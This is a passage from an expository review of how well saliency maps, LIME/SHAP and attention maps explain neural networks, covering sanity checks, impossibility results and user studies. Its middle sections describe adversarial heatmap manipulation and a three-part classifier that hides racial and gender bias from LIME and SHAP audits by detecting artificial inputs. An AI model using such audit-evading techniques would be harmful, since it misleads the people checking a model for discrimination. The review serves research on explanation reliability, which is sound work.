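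The second test shuffles the training labels, so that a picture of a 3 may carry the label "7". Networks trained this way memorised the labels, reaching over 95% accuracy on their training pictures, but did no better than guessing on new ones. Their gradient maps differed substantially from those of properly trained networks, and their Grad-CAM maps were more broken up. The guided maps changed visibly but still showed most of the digit as evidence for the answer. In the integrated gradients maps, many values changed sign but the digit's shape remained, and Adebayo and colleagues thought an analyst could mistake the result for a legitimate explanation.

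In one worrying medical example, researchers drew a guided backpropagation map of a child's X-ray for a network trained to estimate age from bones, then drew another for the same network with random weights. The two maps were nearly indistinguishable, so a doctor could not have told from the map whether the network had learned anything.

### Replies to the randomization test

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) attributed the failures partly to the test images. An image of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a trained network relies on it and a network with random weights also responds to it. Even a good method could therefore produce similar maps for both. Many ImageNet photographs have the same problem because they show one centred object.

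Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which a trained network has to use features that a random network would not single out. They deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to tell whole digits from cut ones. They also put small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and let only one determine the label. Guided backpropagation now passed, highlighting both photographs for a random network but only the espresso for the trained one. In a third task, a digit shared the picture with a rectangle or a circle. One network learned to name the digit and another to name the shape, each with 99% accuracy, and guided backpropagation highlighted the right object for each.

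These results refute the broad claim that guided backpropagation does not depend on the model. They are less reassuring for someone interpreting a map of an ordinary photograph or an X-ray. If the map would look the same for an untrained network, the viewer can't learn anything about the training from it, whether the method or the picture causes the similarity. Yona and Greenfeld also compared example maps, whereas Adebayo and colleagues had measured similarity.

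Other researchers repeated the tests in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021). Every method that leaves the gradient calculation unmodified responded to random weights, which agrees with the original result, but some measurements depended on how the random weights were drawn.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that another test could rank heatmap methods differently from the randomization test. Using 1,000 ImageNet photographs, they replaced the 30 patches that each heatmap ranked highest with blurred copies, one after another, and recorded how far the network's score fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP, which shares out the score layer by layer, clearly beat the plain gradient and integrated gradients. In the randomization test, at least guided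 backpropagation did worse than those two methods.

Binder and colleagues gave two reasons. The first is that noise does well in the randomization test. SSIM contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB measures how far maps A and B vary together within a patch, σ_A² and σ_B² measure how much each varies on its own, and C is a constant. For two unrelated maps of pure noise, σ_AB is zero and the factor is small. A method that returned random dots would therefore get an excellent score while explaining nothing. Gradient maps are grainy, so they get some of the same advantage.

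The second reason is that randomizing the top of a network leaves part of its behaviour intact. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of lake, nothing above them can respond to it either, so a faithful heatmap should not highlight the lake before or after the randomization. Some networks also have connections that skip layers. When Binder and colleagues randomized one layer of such a network, the network's scores for the 1,000 labels stayed correlated with the originals, so a faithful heatmap should have changed little.

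This argument is sound as long as the lower layers keep their learned weights, but it does not explain the X-ray, where all the weights were random. The blurring result may also have another explanation, because blurring the parts with the sharpest edges may lower the score whatever the network has learned. Including an edge detector in the comparison would have been useful. Five of the six researchers had helped to invent LRP, one of the methods that does poorly in the test they criticised. It is still reasonable to use randomization as a pass-or-fail check, as they recommend, and not to rank methods by how much their maps change.

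Integrated gradients can pass or fail the test depending on how its heatmaps are processed before they are compared. Binder and colleagues cite a reply by Sundararajan and Taly, two of the method's inventors, who showed that it passes if the signs of the attributions are kept. In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to fix the test with two new versions. One averages over several samples to reduce the effect of noise, and the other does not use similarity measures.

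### Same answer, different heatmap

Other tests keep the network's answer fixed and check whether the heatmap changes. In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) built two networks that gave identical answers. The first took images of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. The second took the same images with 1 subtracted from every pixel, and they adjusted the constants in its first layer to cancel the difference.

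For example, a neuron in the first network has a weight of 2 and receives a pixel value of 0.5, so its total is 2 × 0.5 = 1. In the second network, the weight is the same, but the pixel value is −0.5 and the neuron adds a constant of 2, so the total is still 2 × (−0.5) + 2 = 1. The gradient is 2 in both networks, but some methods multiply the gradient by the pixel value, which gives 1 in the first and −1 in the second.

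Kindermans and colleagues found the same pattern in the full networks. The plain gradient and guided backpropagation gave identical maps for both, while LRP and the gradient multiplied by the input did not. Integrated gradients gave identical maps with a black reference image but not with an all-zero one. For the second network, zero was the value of white ink, so the method was comparing the digit with a white image. If the reference is shifted along with the input, integrated gradients gives the same map for both networks. The result is therefore better evidence of how much the choice of reference matters than of a fault in the formula.

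The shift can vary from pixel to pixel. Kindermans and colleagues calculated one that would make a hand-drawn cat appear in the explanation of a digit, and limited it to 0.3 per pixel so that the digit stayed visible. The cat appeared in the heatmaps from LRP and from integrated gradients with either reference. A similar manipulation of an audio or language model would be much harder to spot than a cat in a heatmap of a digit.

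Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, changed photographs too slightly for people to notice, without changing the network. They used 512 ImageNet photographs that the network had classified correctly, and changed each pixel by at most 8 on a scale that usually runs from 0 to 255. Even when they moved pixels up or down at random, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 hottest pixels stayed in that group, on average, for the plain gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. Changes chosen to disturb the map altered it far more. In one photograph, the hottest area moved from a lorry to a cloud above it while the label stayed "trailer truck". *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018) also shows two dog photographs that look alike and get almost the same probability for "bull mastiff" (0.7308 and 0.7307) but have very different gradient maps.

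Ghorbani and colleagues did not conclude that the heatmaps were wrong. Suppose a model outputs the larger of two numbers. For the input (1.00, 0.99) the gradient is (1, 0), and for (0.99, 1.00) it is (0, 1). The inputs are nearly the same and the output is 1.00 both times, yet the gradient assigns all the credit to a different number. Both maps correctly describe how the model responds to small changes. A deep network has many such switching points, and the gradient is accurate on each side of them. But it describes only one exact photograph, and a person who sees a lorry highlighted will assume that the explanation holds for every photograph that looks the same. The overlap figure also overstates the damage done by random noise, since the maps kept their overall shape.

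Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that an attacker can choose the new map in advance. Starting from a photograph x, they searched for an altered version x′ that minimises

‖h(x′) − target‖² + γ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖²

Here h is the heatmap, g is the network's output and γ sets how strictly the output must stay the same. After a few thousand steps, a photograph of a dog had the heatmap of a cat. In another example, the heatmap spelled out a sentence saying it had been manipulated. The tests covered 100 photographs for each of six methods, including guided backpropagation, LRP and integrated gradients, and the network's label never changed.

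Dombrowski and colleagues traced the weakness to the sharp corner in the ReLU. They proposed calculating the heatmap with a rounded version instead:

softplus(x) = (1/β) × log(1 + exp(βx))

A smaller β gives a rounder curve, and they proved that the largest possible change in a gradient map shrinks in proportion to β. In their experiments, lowering β restored the original maps. An attacker who knows about the smoothing can target the smoothed map, but with much less success. However, the new heatmap describes a smoothed copy of the network, not quite the network in use.

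An owner who wants to hide something can also change the model, as *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) argued for gradient-type explanations. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, did this to the two methods that explain a model by altering its input. Most of the altered inputs look nothing like real data, and Slack and colleagues used the difference to build a classifier in three parts:

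1. A biased rule makes the real decisions.
2. A harmless rule uses only a feature unrelated to race or gender.
3. A detector sends inputs that look real to the biased rule and all others to the harmless one.

Slack and colleagues tested a deliberately biased model on records of 6,172 defendants from Florida. It labelled real African-American defendants high-risk purely because of their race, but applied a harmless rule to artificial records. LIME and SHAP work mostly with artificial records, so their explanations mostly reflected the harmless rule. Slack and colleagues report that neither method marked race as important for any defendant in the test set. They obtained similar results with crime figures for 1,994 communities and with records of 1,000 German loan applicants, for whom the biased rule used only gender.

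The experiment depends on a dishonest owner, so it does not show that LIME misleads people about ordinary classifiers. It does show that LIME or SHAP alone cannot clear a classifier of discrimination when the owner has a reason to hide it. An auditor could have detected this classifier's discrimination without any explanation method, by changing the race in real records and comparing the decisions. Researchers were still proposing defences in *SHLIME* (2025).

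### Removing pixels and training again

When researchers blank out a heatmap's hottest pixels, the unfamiliar holes alone may lower the network's score. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with a constant colour. A standard network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but new networks trained on the altered photographs reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore held most of the information needed, and most of the original fall came from the unfamiliarity of the altered photographs.

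Their own test, ROAR (for "remove and retrain"), builds on this:

1. Use a method to rank the pixels of every training and test photograph.
2. Replace the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour.
3. Train five new networks from scratch on the result and average their accuracy.
4. Do the same with pixels chosen at random and by an edge detector.

If a heatmap method finds the pixels that matter, networks trained on images without those pixels should perform worse than networks trained on images with random pixels removed. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 versions of the heatmap methods on three collections of photographs, which required 540 altered datasets. The plain gradient, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients did no better than random choice. SmoothGrad did worse than the single maps it averages. Only two variants clearly beat random choice. One squares the noisy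 maps before averaging them, and the other, VarGrad, measures how much the maps vary.

These results are weaker evidence against the popular methods than they appear, because the new networks are not the network that the heatmaps explain. For the horse classifier that relied on a source tag in the corner of the photographs, a faithful heatmap would highlight the tag. With the tag gone, a new network could learn to recognise the horse itself, so its accuracy might hardly fall and the faithful heatmap would get a poor score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledged that accuracy may not drop when another part of the picture carries the same information. Neighbouring pixels usually do. ROAR therefore measures how much useful information a method removes from a collection of pictures, which is related to faithfulness but not the same.

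A heatmap's shape also affects how well it does on ROAR. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) applied the test to CIFAR-10, a set of small images. With integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, accuracy did not drop until 70% of the pixels were removed. Grad-CAM and the paper's own method did much better, and smoothing the new method's maps improved its results further. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023), in a version for a 2026 workshop, reports that ROAR and a related test are persistently biased toward blurry maps. One likely reason is that a network can guess a few scattered missing pixels from those around them, but not a large missing patch. Grad-CAM's maps are naturally blurry, so some of its success may come from this bias rather than from faithfulness to the model.

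### What the proofs rule out

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) shows that scores from complete and linear methods can be no better than random guessing as a guide to how a model behaves. Completeness and linearity are two of the axioms behind integrated gradients and SHAP. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change in the output between the reference and the real input. It is linear if its scores for the sum of two models equal the sum of its scores for each. The theorem also assumes that the possible models are varied enough, a condition that neural networks easily meet.

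A model with one input shows where the difficulty comes from. Suppose that the reference is 0, the real input is 2, and there are two candidate models:

- Model A outputs x, so it rises steadily from 0 to 2.
- Model B rises to 3 at x = 1 and then falls, reaching 2 at x = 2.

Any complete method must give the input a score of 2 for both models, because both outputs went from 0 to 2. But if x rises to 2.1, model A's output rises to 2.1 and model B's falls to 1.9. If x is an applicant's income and the output is a credit score, the applicant can't learn from the explanation whether earning a little more would help, but can find out by running the model once with the higher income.

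The theorem covers several uses of attributions: describing what a model does near one input, finding features it should not rely on, and telling people how to get a different decision. It shows only that complete and linear methods can fail at these tasks, and a trained network may behave better than the worst case. The plain gradient is not complete, so the theorem does not apply to it. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly on inputs chosen to answer that question, which can work better than many complicated attribution methods.

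*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a different limit, and a computer has checked a formal version of the proof. When two features carry nearly the same information, two equally accurate models may rely on different ones. A faithful ranking must then put a different feature first for each model, while a stable ranking must be the same for both. No ranking can be both faithful and stable unless it leaves the two features tied. Neighbouring pixels are an extreme case. Someone with a single finished model can accept that the explanation may change after retraining, but a scientist who wants to learn which of two related measurements matters in the world needs a stable ranking.

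### Choosing between the tests

The tests disagree about which methods are good:

| Method | Weights replaced by random ones | Input shifted, answers unchanged | Top pixels removed, network retrained | Top patches blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Map changes | Map stays the same | No better than random | Worse than guided backpropagation |
| Guided backpropagation | Map stays nearly the same on ordinary photographs | Map stays the same | No better than random | Better than the gradient |
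| Integrated gradients | Signs change, outline remains | Depends on the reference | No better than random | Worse than guided backpropagation |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes, but SSIM stays high | – | Does well on CIFAR-10 | – |

The tests give conflicting results partly because they have flaws, such as the advantages that noise and blur give a map, and partly because they measure different things. A map can depend on the learned weights without showing which pixels the network used, or cover the right object without depending much on the weights.

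Researchers still often read too much into a pass on the randomization test. The test can expose a method whose heatmaps depend little on training, but it cannot confirm that a map is right, since a method that drew random dots would pass too. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) introduced an image classifier with built-in heatmaps and ran the test as a routine check. The maps changed when the weights became random, and the paper mistakenly takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls correcting for random-network results "a low bar" and asks researchers to state which questions an explanation should answer, then measure how often it answers them correctly.

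Bilodeau and colleagues drew similar advice from their theorem, and it is the most useful guidance in this literature. To test whether a classifier relies on a source tag, researchers can cut the tag out and paste it elsewhere, as was done with the horse photographs. But somebody has to suspect the tag first. Heatmaps remain useful for finding features to test, even when the method has failed some of the tests, provided that someone then runs the experiment.

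## What people conclude from a convincing explanation

A heatmap that misrepresents a network does harm only if someone believes it. Researchers have tested whether people believe such heatmaps, and whether explanations help people use or judge a model. The results support some, but not all, of the warnings about persuasive pictures.

### The argument about visual appeal

Leavitt and Morcos began by discussing the limits of intuition. In many dimensions, nearly all values drawn from a bell curve lie in a thin shell some distance from the centre. Most people expect them to cluster around the middle, as they do in one dimension. Neural networks also work in very many dimensions, so intuitions about them need checking.

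Pictures make it easy to skip checking whether an explanation is faithful. According to Leavitt and Morcos, a vivid graphic gives people a strong feeling of understanding whether or not it is faithful. Nobody can look through pictures for every input, network and setting, so researchers look at a few, which hides variation, and they may unintentionally pick ones that exaggerate a pattern. Leavitt and Morcos compared this to a Rorschach test, in which people see in an inkblot what they already have in mind. Gradient methods also naturally emphasise edges, which people already find important, so gradient heatmaps tend to match what a person expects even if they reveal nothing about the network.

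The randomization test supports the point about edges, since some heatmaps kept the outline of the photograph after the network had lost everything it learned. But Leavitt and Morcos cited no experiment for the claim that vivid graphics create a false feeling of understanding. The two user studies they cited tested whether heatmaps help people predict a network's answers, and heatmaps could fail to do that without making people think they understand the network when they don't.

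### Data scientists and charts they misread

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, studied people who build models for a living. Each participant used one of two free tools. SHAP was applied to a complicated model, while InterpretML drew charts of a readable model that adds up a separate curve for each feature. Both models used 1994 US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000.

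The researchers built six common problems into the task, most of them faults in the data. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age, so that predicted income jumped at 38. They watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company work through the charts with a printed tutorial. Only four noticed anything odd about age. On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems, even though any mention of confusion or suspicion counted as finding one. Participants still rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One saw the jump at 38 and commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

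In a follow-up survey of 197 people with machine learning experience, about half saw the real charts. The others saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared the most important. The rearranged charts lowered people's confidence that the model was reasonable, but they made no significant difference to how reasonable people found the explanations, how often they voiced suspicions, or how ready they thought the model was for deployment. Across both groups, about two thirds rated the model as more ready than not. For each type of chart, fewer than 6% could accurately describe what its score axis meant.

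People with more machine learning experience read the charts more accurately and gave lower deployment ratings. But one participant with four years of experience saw the rearranged charts and reported no problems.

The survey is good evidence that professionals misread these charts, but weaker evidence that the charts persuaded them to deploy the model, because every participant saw charts of some kind. Many attributed their high ratings to their own experience or the model's performance figures, so they might have been just as willing to deploy it without any explanation.

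### Predicting what a model will do

*It Takes Two to Tango* (Chandrasekaran, Yadav and colleagues, 2017) used the kind of test that Doshi-Velez and Kim had suggested, in which people predict a model's output. The model was a network that answered questions about photographs and had predictable habits, such as usually answering "no" to "Is it raining?" whatever the photograph showed. Workers on Mechanical Turk practised on 50 photographs and took a test on 50 more. Some predicted whether the network would answer correctly, and others predicted its exact answer from 1,000 possibilities.

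*Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues, 2018) reports that people predicted a network's behavior better when they were told, after each practice photograph, what it had done. This feedback raised their accuracy at predicting exact answers from 21.27% to 51.11%, and at predicting success or failure by 13 percentage points from 62.66%. Adding an attention map, a Grad-CAM heatmap or a chart of the network's confidence brought no significant improvement. Only 14 people tried each combination of task and explanation, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. Other groups saw explanations without feedback, or only during practice, and again there was no significant benefit.

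The later paper also suggests that the heatmaps contained useful information that people missed. A small program given the question and the Grad-CAM heatmap predicted the network's failures with 73.14% accuracy. A similar program given the question and the network's own image features reached 65%. The comparison with people is not fair, because the programs had learned from a large dataset rather than 50 photographs. When the researchers tried the tasks themselves, they found it easy to see nonexistent patterns in the explanations.

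Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, did find a benefit from heatmaps. They asked 64 people with technical backgrounds to predict whether a network would detect a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. For each photograph, participants could study 12 similar ones with the network's results, and half of the participants also saw LRP heatmaps of those examples. The heatmap group was right 60.7% of the time and the other group 55.1% (p = 0.045).

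Neither group was good at predicting the network's mistakes. Participants predicted a correct result 67.3% of the time, but the network was right on only 42.9% of the photographs. When the network missed an animal that was there, participants predicted the error 36.7% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

The heatmaps had a much larger effect on what people believed the network was using. Participants named features they thought mattered, and the researchers sorted these into parts that a heatmap can highlight, such as ears and legs, and general properties, such as colour or background. Parts made up 83.9% of the features named by people who saw heatmaps and 54.6% of those named by people who did not. Some of this difference probably reflected real learning, since predictions improved slightly. But a heatmap cannot easily show that a network depends on contrast or lighting, and Alqaraawi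 and colleagues warned that people may stop considering such causes. They had chosen LRP over LIME partly because most people in their pilot studies preferred how it outlined objects.

### Good, faulty and random explanations

If people judge an explanation by its content, a bad one should lower their trust in the model. Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, tested this with 1,058 Mechanical Turk workers who guessed people's ages from photographs. Most groups also saw the guess of a fairly accurate network, and some saw a heatmap with it. The good heatmaps were made by applying integrated gradients to that network. The faulty ones came from a second network, which had learned to use the background because the researchers had made the background's brightness depend on the person's age. A third set was random and highlighted areas near the edge of the photograph,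 away from the face.

| Shown with the photograph | Average error in years |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.0 |
| Network's guess | 8.4 |
| Guess and good heatmap | 8.0 |
| Guess and faulty heatmap | 8.5 |
| Guess and random heatmap | 8.7 |
| Guess from an AI introduced as "Pat" | 8.0 |

Seeing the network's guess helped, but adding a heatmap of any kind made no further significant difference. Giving the network a name and a picture worked as well as the good heatmaps. The experiment had a 93% chance of detecting a difference of one year, so it could have missed a smaller one.

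The result doesn't fit well with the claim that heatmaps win trust by their looks. Chu and colleagues measured trust by how close people's guesses came to the network's. If any scientific-looking picture were persuasive, even the random heatmaps should have brought the guesses closer, but none of the heatmaps did so significantly. Yet when people rated how clear and reasonable the explanations were on a seven-point scale, the random heatmaps scored 4.71 and the good ones 5.37. One worker noticed that the network had located the face poorly but went along with its guesses because the ages sounded about right. People can apparently accept a bad explanation, or notice that it is bad, without changing what they do.

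In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) also used random explanations, as a placebo. They showed 796 workers bar charts of the features behind two models of Airbnb prices and asked which model would be more accurate. Both models had to predict New York prices, but one had learned from New York listings and the other from Los Angeles listings, so the New York model was more accurate.

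On a dataset of 19 numerical features, people chose correctly 52.6% of the time with SHAP and 49.5% with the placebo. On a version with eight more features, mostly yes-or-no categories, the figures were 69.5% and 60.2%. SHAP therefore helped only on the larger version. On that version, people who saw charts of the weights in a simple linear model chose correctly 46.7% of the time, less often than with the placebo, although researchers often assume that such models are easy to understand.

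The placebo group scored 60.2%. Dinu and colleagues suspected that people had picked the model with the smaller error on the example in front of them, which gave the right answer in six of the ten examples. Without the placebo group, a score of 60% for a real method would have looked like evidence that its explanations worked.

*A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, a 2025 survey, describes an experiment in which meaningless explanations made it harder for the 60 participants to judge how well a system performed.

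### Finding a flaw without a warning

LIME's husky-and-wolf experiment left open whether explanations can reveal a flaw that users do not suspect. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained some models to rely on a false cue, such as a hospital tag on an X-ray, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background, and checked that adding the cue changed the models' answers.

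Then 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, assessed dog-breed classifiers. The researchers warned one of two groups about possible false cues. Participants saw either no explanation or one of three kinds: SmoothGrad heatmaps; TCAV, which scores how much a concept such as stripes affects the output; or the training examples that most influenced the output. They rated how likely they were to recommend the model, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings.

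| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

People rejected the flawed model only when they had been given a warning and saw a TCAV explanation. The heatmaps helped somewhat, since people who saw them rated the flawed model 3, one point lower than people who saw no explanation, and rated the sound model 4. But 3 is the midpoint of the scale, and a hospital could still deploy a model that its reviewers felt neutral about.

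Adebayo and colleagues also compared the heatmaps without users. On X-rays with a tag, all four heatmap methods they tested tended to highlight the tag even when the model did not rely on it. Guided backpropagation was the best at highlighting the tag when a model did use it, but it also gave the most false alarms. Someone who investigates every highlighted tag will therefore sometimes suspect a model that does not rely on the tag.

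*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argued in reply that some post hoc explanations may be effective at revealing unknown cues, and proposed a way to score how well methods do this. The two positions are compatible because an explanation may contain traces of a flaw that people overlook, as with the Grad-CAM heatmaps that helped a program predict failures.

### Where explanations helped

These experiments disagree largely because they gave people different tasks. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies of heatmaps for images. Heatmaps sometimes improved people's performance, but often had no effect or even made it worse. They helped more often when the task was about the AI, such as predicting its answer or finding its bias, than when people had to judge the image itself.

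Heatmaps also helped in different cases for the two kinds of task. When people were judging the AI, heatmaps usually helped only if the AI was wrong, which makes sense because a heatmap centred on the wrong part of a photograph can reveal a mistake. For judging the image, they usually helped only if the AI was right, probably because they pointed people to the relevant spot.

Heatmaps are most useful to people who can check the highlighted area themselves. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) cites experiments by Senoner and colleagues in which heatmaps helped experts find manufacturing defects and interpret medical images. An inspector who sees a highlighted scratch can look at the product and decide whether it is defective, so the heatmap doesn't need to be faithful to the model as long as it highlights the scratch. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and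 Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), experts given explanations based on named concepts were 75% accurate, and those who also saw heatmaps were 81.7% accurate, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09).

Müller found that the choice of heatmap method had surprisingly little effect on performance. Methods that do very differently in the randomization test may therefore seem about equally useful to the people working with them, so experience is unlikely to lead users to abandon the less faithful ones.

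The largest recent synthesis is more favourable to explanations, though it covers generative AI rather than heatmaps. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to collect 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI help did better than people alone, by about half a standard deviation, and the gain was larger when the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002). Vaccaro and colleagues treat this difference as a hypothesis to test, because the experiments with explanations may also have differed from the rest in other ways. The difference also doesn't show that the explanations were true. People gained more when the AI was better at the task than they were, and an explanation that merely persuaded them to follow a stronger AI would improve their results.

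### Whether pictures are special

People may trust an explanation more because it is a picture, or simply because they received an explanation. Truss and colleagues showed 128 people charts from SHAP, LIME, heatmaps and other methods, with and without a paragraph written by a language model to explain the chart. Adding the text to the same charts raised people's ratings of their own understanding by 0.35 points and their trust by 0.26 points on five-point scales. The gains were largest among people who knew least about such charts. The researchers did not test whether anyone understood the models better.

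*Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) more directly compared formats for explaining software that searches for good settings by trial and error. Rules, visual explanations and explanations in ordinary language each raised overall trust significantly. Rules raised trust on five of six subscales, visual explanations on three and ordinary language on one, which suggests that visual appeal was not the main source of trust.

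Psychologists have been through a similar episode. McCabe and Castel (2008), in *Seeing is believing*, gave people short articles about brain research, some of which drew bad conclusions. One argued that watching television improves mathematical ability because watching television and doing mathematics activate the same part of the brain. Readers rated the scientific reasoning more highly when an article came with a brain image than when it came with a bar graph or no picture. The finding matched what many people already suspected about brain scans, and it became well known.

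Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013) wanted to build on the effect but could not reproduce it. In *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, they reported ten replications with nearly 2,000 people. After combining their results with the original data, they concluded that a brain image had little or no influence.

The replications are a good reason not to assume that pictures are persuasive, but they do not show that heatmaps are harmless. The brain images illustrated arguments that readers could assess without them, whereas a heatmap is itself the explanation, and viewers usually have nothing to check it against. The psychologists changed the picture and kept the article the same. An equivalent test in interpretability would describe one method to several groups of researchers, with a different format for each group (a striking figure, a plain table or only text), and record how many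 in each group went on to use the method. None of the experiments above did this, and most measured how people use a model's explanations, not how researchers choose their tools.

The closest evidence on that decision comes from remarks by the data scientists whom Kaur and colleagues observed. One trusted InterpretML more because it was the only tool they had worked with that showed pictures of models. Another said of SHAP, "I guess this is a publicly available tool... must be doing something right." A third did not fully understand SHAP values but accepted them because the tool was popular.

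## Attention maps as explanations of language models

Attention is a step in which a neural network combines information from several words, giving each word a weight. Researchers introduced it in 2014 to improve machine translation, and large language models now depend on it. Attention maps display these weights. Researchers soon presented the maps as explanations of what a network was doing, but the best-known tests of that claim came only in 2019.

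### How attention works

Earlier translation networks squeezed an English sentence of any length into one list of numbers, then wrote the French sentence from that list. They did badly on long sentences. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, kept a separate list, or vector, for each English word. Before writing French word i, their network takes three steps:

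1. It gives each English position j a score, eᵢⱼ, for how well that position matches the French word that comes next.
2. It turns the scores into weights: αᵢⱼ = exp(eᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(eᵢₖ)
3. It multiplies each English vector hⱼ by its weight and adds up the results: cᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼhⱼ

The network then uses cᵢ to choose the French word. If three English words have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

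Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, apply attention within a single text. They compute three vectors for each word, called a query, a key and a value. To score word j for word i, the network multiplies the query of i by the key of j, entry by entry, and adds up the products. It turns the scores into weights as before, multiplies each value by its weight, and adds up the results. Each such calculation is called an attention head. The standard version of BERT, a Google language model from 2018, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so it produces 144 attention maps for each text.

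Attention weights are easy to interpret as an explanation. They are positive and add up to 1, so they look like shares of responsibility for the output. The network already computes them when it runs, and a programmer can display them directly as shading over a sentence. The name "attention" also suggests that the network concentrates on the words with the largest weights.

### Translation grids, captions and grammar

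Bahdanau and colleagues printed four grids with the English words along one side and the French words along the other, using brighter squares for larger weights. Most of the bright squares lie on the diagonal because the two languages mostly use the same word order. For "European Economic Area" they run backwards because the French phrase reverses the order and starts with "zone". Anyone who knows both languages can see that the grid matches the right words. Bahdanau and colleagues also chose their examples more fairly than usual, picking three of the four sentences at random from the test sentences of 10 to 20 words with no unknown words.

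The main reason to adopt attention was that it improved translation, so researchers would have wanted it even without the grids of its weights. On BLEU, a standard measure of how closely a translation matches human ones, the network with attention scored 26.75 and a similar network without it scored 17.82.

*Show, Attend and Tell* (Xu, Ba and colleagues, 2015) applied attention to photographs. Its network writes a caption one word at a time, and for each word it weights every position in a 14-by-14 grid. In the figures, a white glow covers the frisbee or the bird as the network produces that word. Xu and colleagues made the glow by enlarging the grid 16 times and blurring it. Each position responds to a wide area that overlaps with its neighbours' areas, so the smooth shapes suggest more precision than the weights have. The captions did very well on standard measures, but the evidence for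 the maps consisted of examples, which the paper described as matching human intuition very strongly. Some examples were mistaken captions, where the glow suggested what the network had confused with something else.

Vig (2019), in *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model*, presented BertViz, a free tool that displays one attention head, all heads at once, or the individual numbers that produce a weight. One demonstration used OpenAI's language model GPT-2 and a sentence about a doctor asking a nurse a question. When the next word was "She", one head put most weight on "nurse"; when it was "He", the head put more on "doctor". Vig suggested that this head might be a source of gender bias. GPT-2's continuations also treated "She" as the nurse and "He" as the doctor, but Vig did not alter the head to check whether it caused this. Vig cited the first major criticism of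 attention maps, published four months earlier, and acknowledged that the maps' value for explaining single predictions might be limited.

In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) relied more on measurement than on illustration. For each attention head in BERT, they linked every word to the word the head gave the most weight, then compared these links with the grammar linguists had marked in a collection of newspaper sentences. Their baseline always picked a word at a fixed distance, such as the next word.

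| Grammatical relation | Best head | Fixed-distance baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun ("the" and "cat") | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| Direct object and verb | 86.8% | 40.0% |
| Possessive | 80.5% | 47.7% |
| Noun modifying another noun | 70.4% | 70.2% |
| All relations together | 34.5% | 26.3% |

Some of BERT's attention heads track particular grammatical relations remarkably well, though nobody trained BERT on grammar. But no single head comes close to covering all of grammar, and Clark and colleagues pointed out that their example pictures showed relations the heads tracked especially well. In *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, Htut, Phang and Bordia (2019) also found heads that specialized in certain relations, but none that did well across grammar as a whole.

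The same analysis also showed why a large attention weight may not indicate importance. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of BERT's attention went to a marker that merely separates pieces of text. Clark and colleagues calculated gradients and found that changing the weight on this marker hardly affected the output. They suspected that a head attends to the marker when the head's usual function doesn't apply to the text.

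### Different weights, same output

Suppose that three words carry the values 1, 3 and 2, and that the rest of the network receives only their weighted sum. Two very different sets of weights give the same result:

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 + 0 × 2 = 2

0 × 1 + 0 × 3 + 1 × 2 = 2

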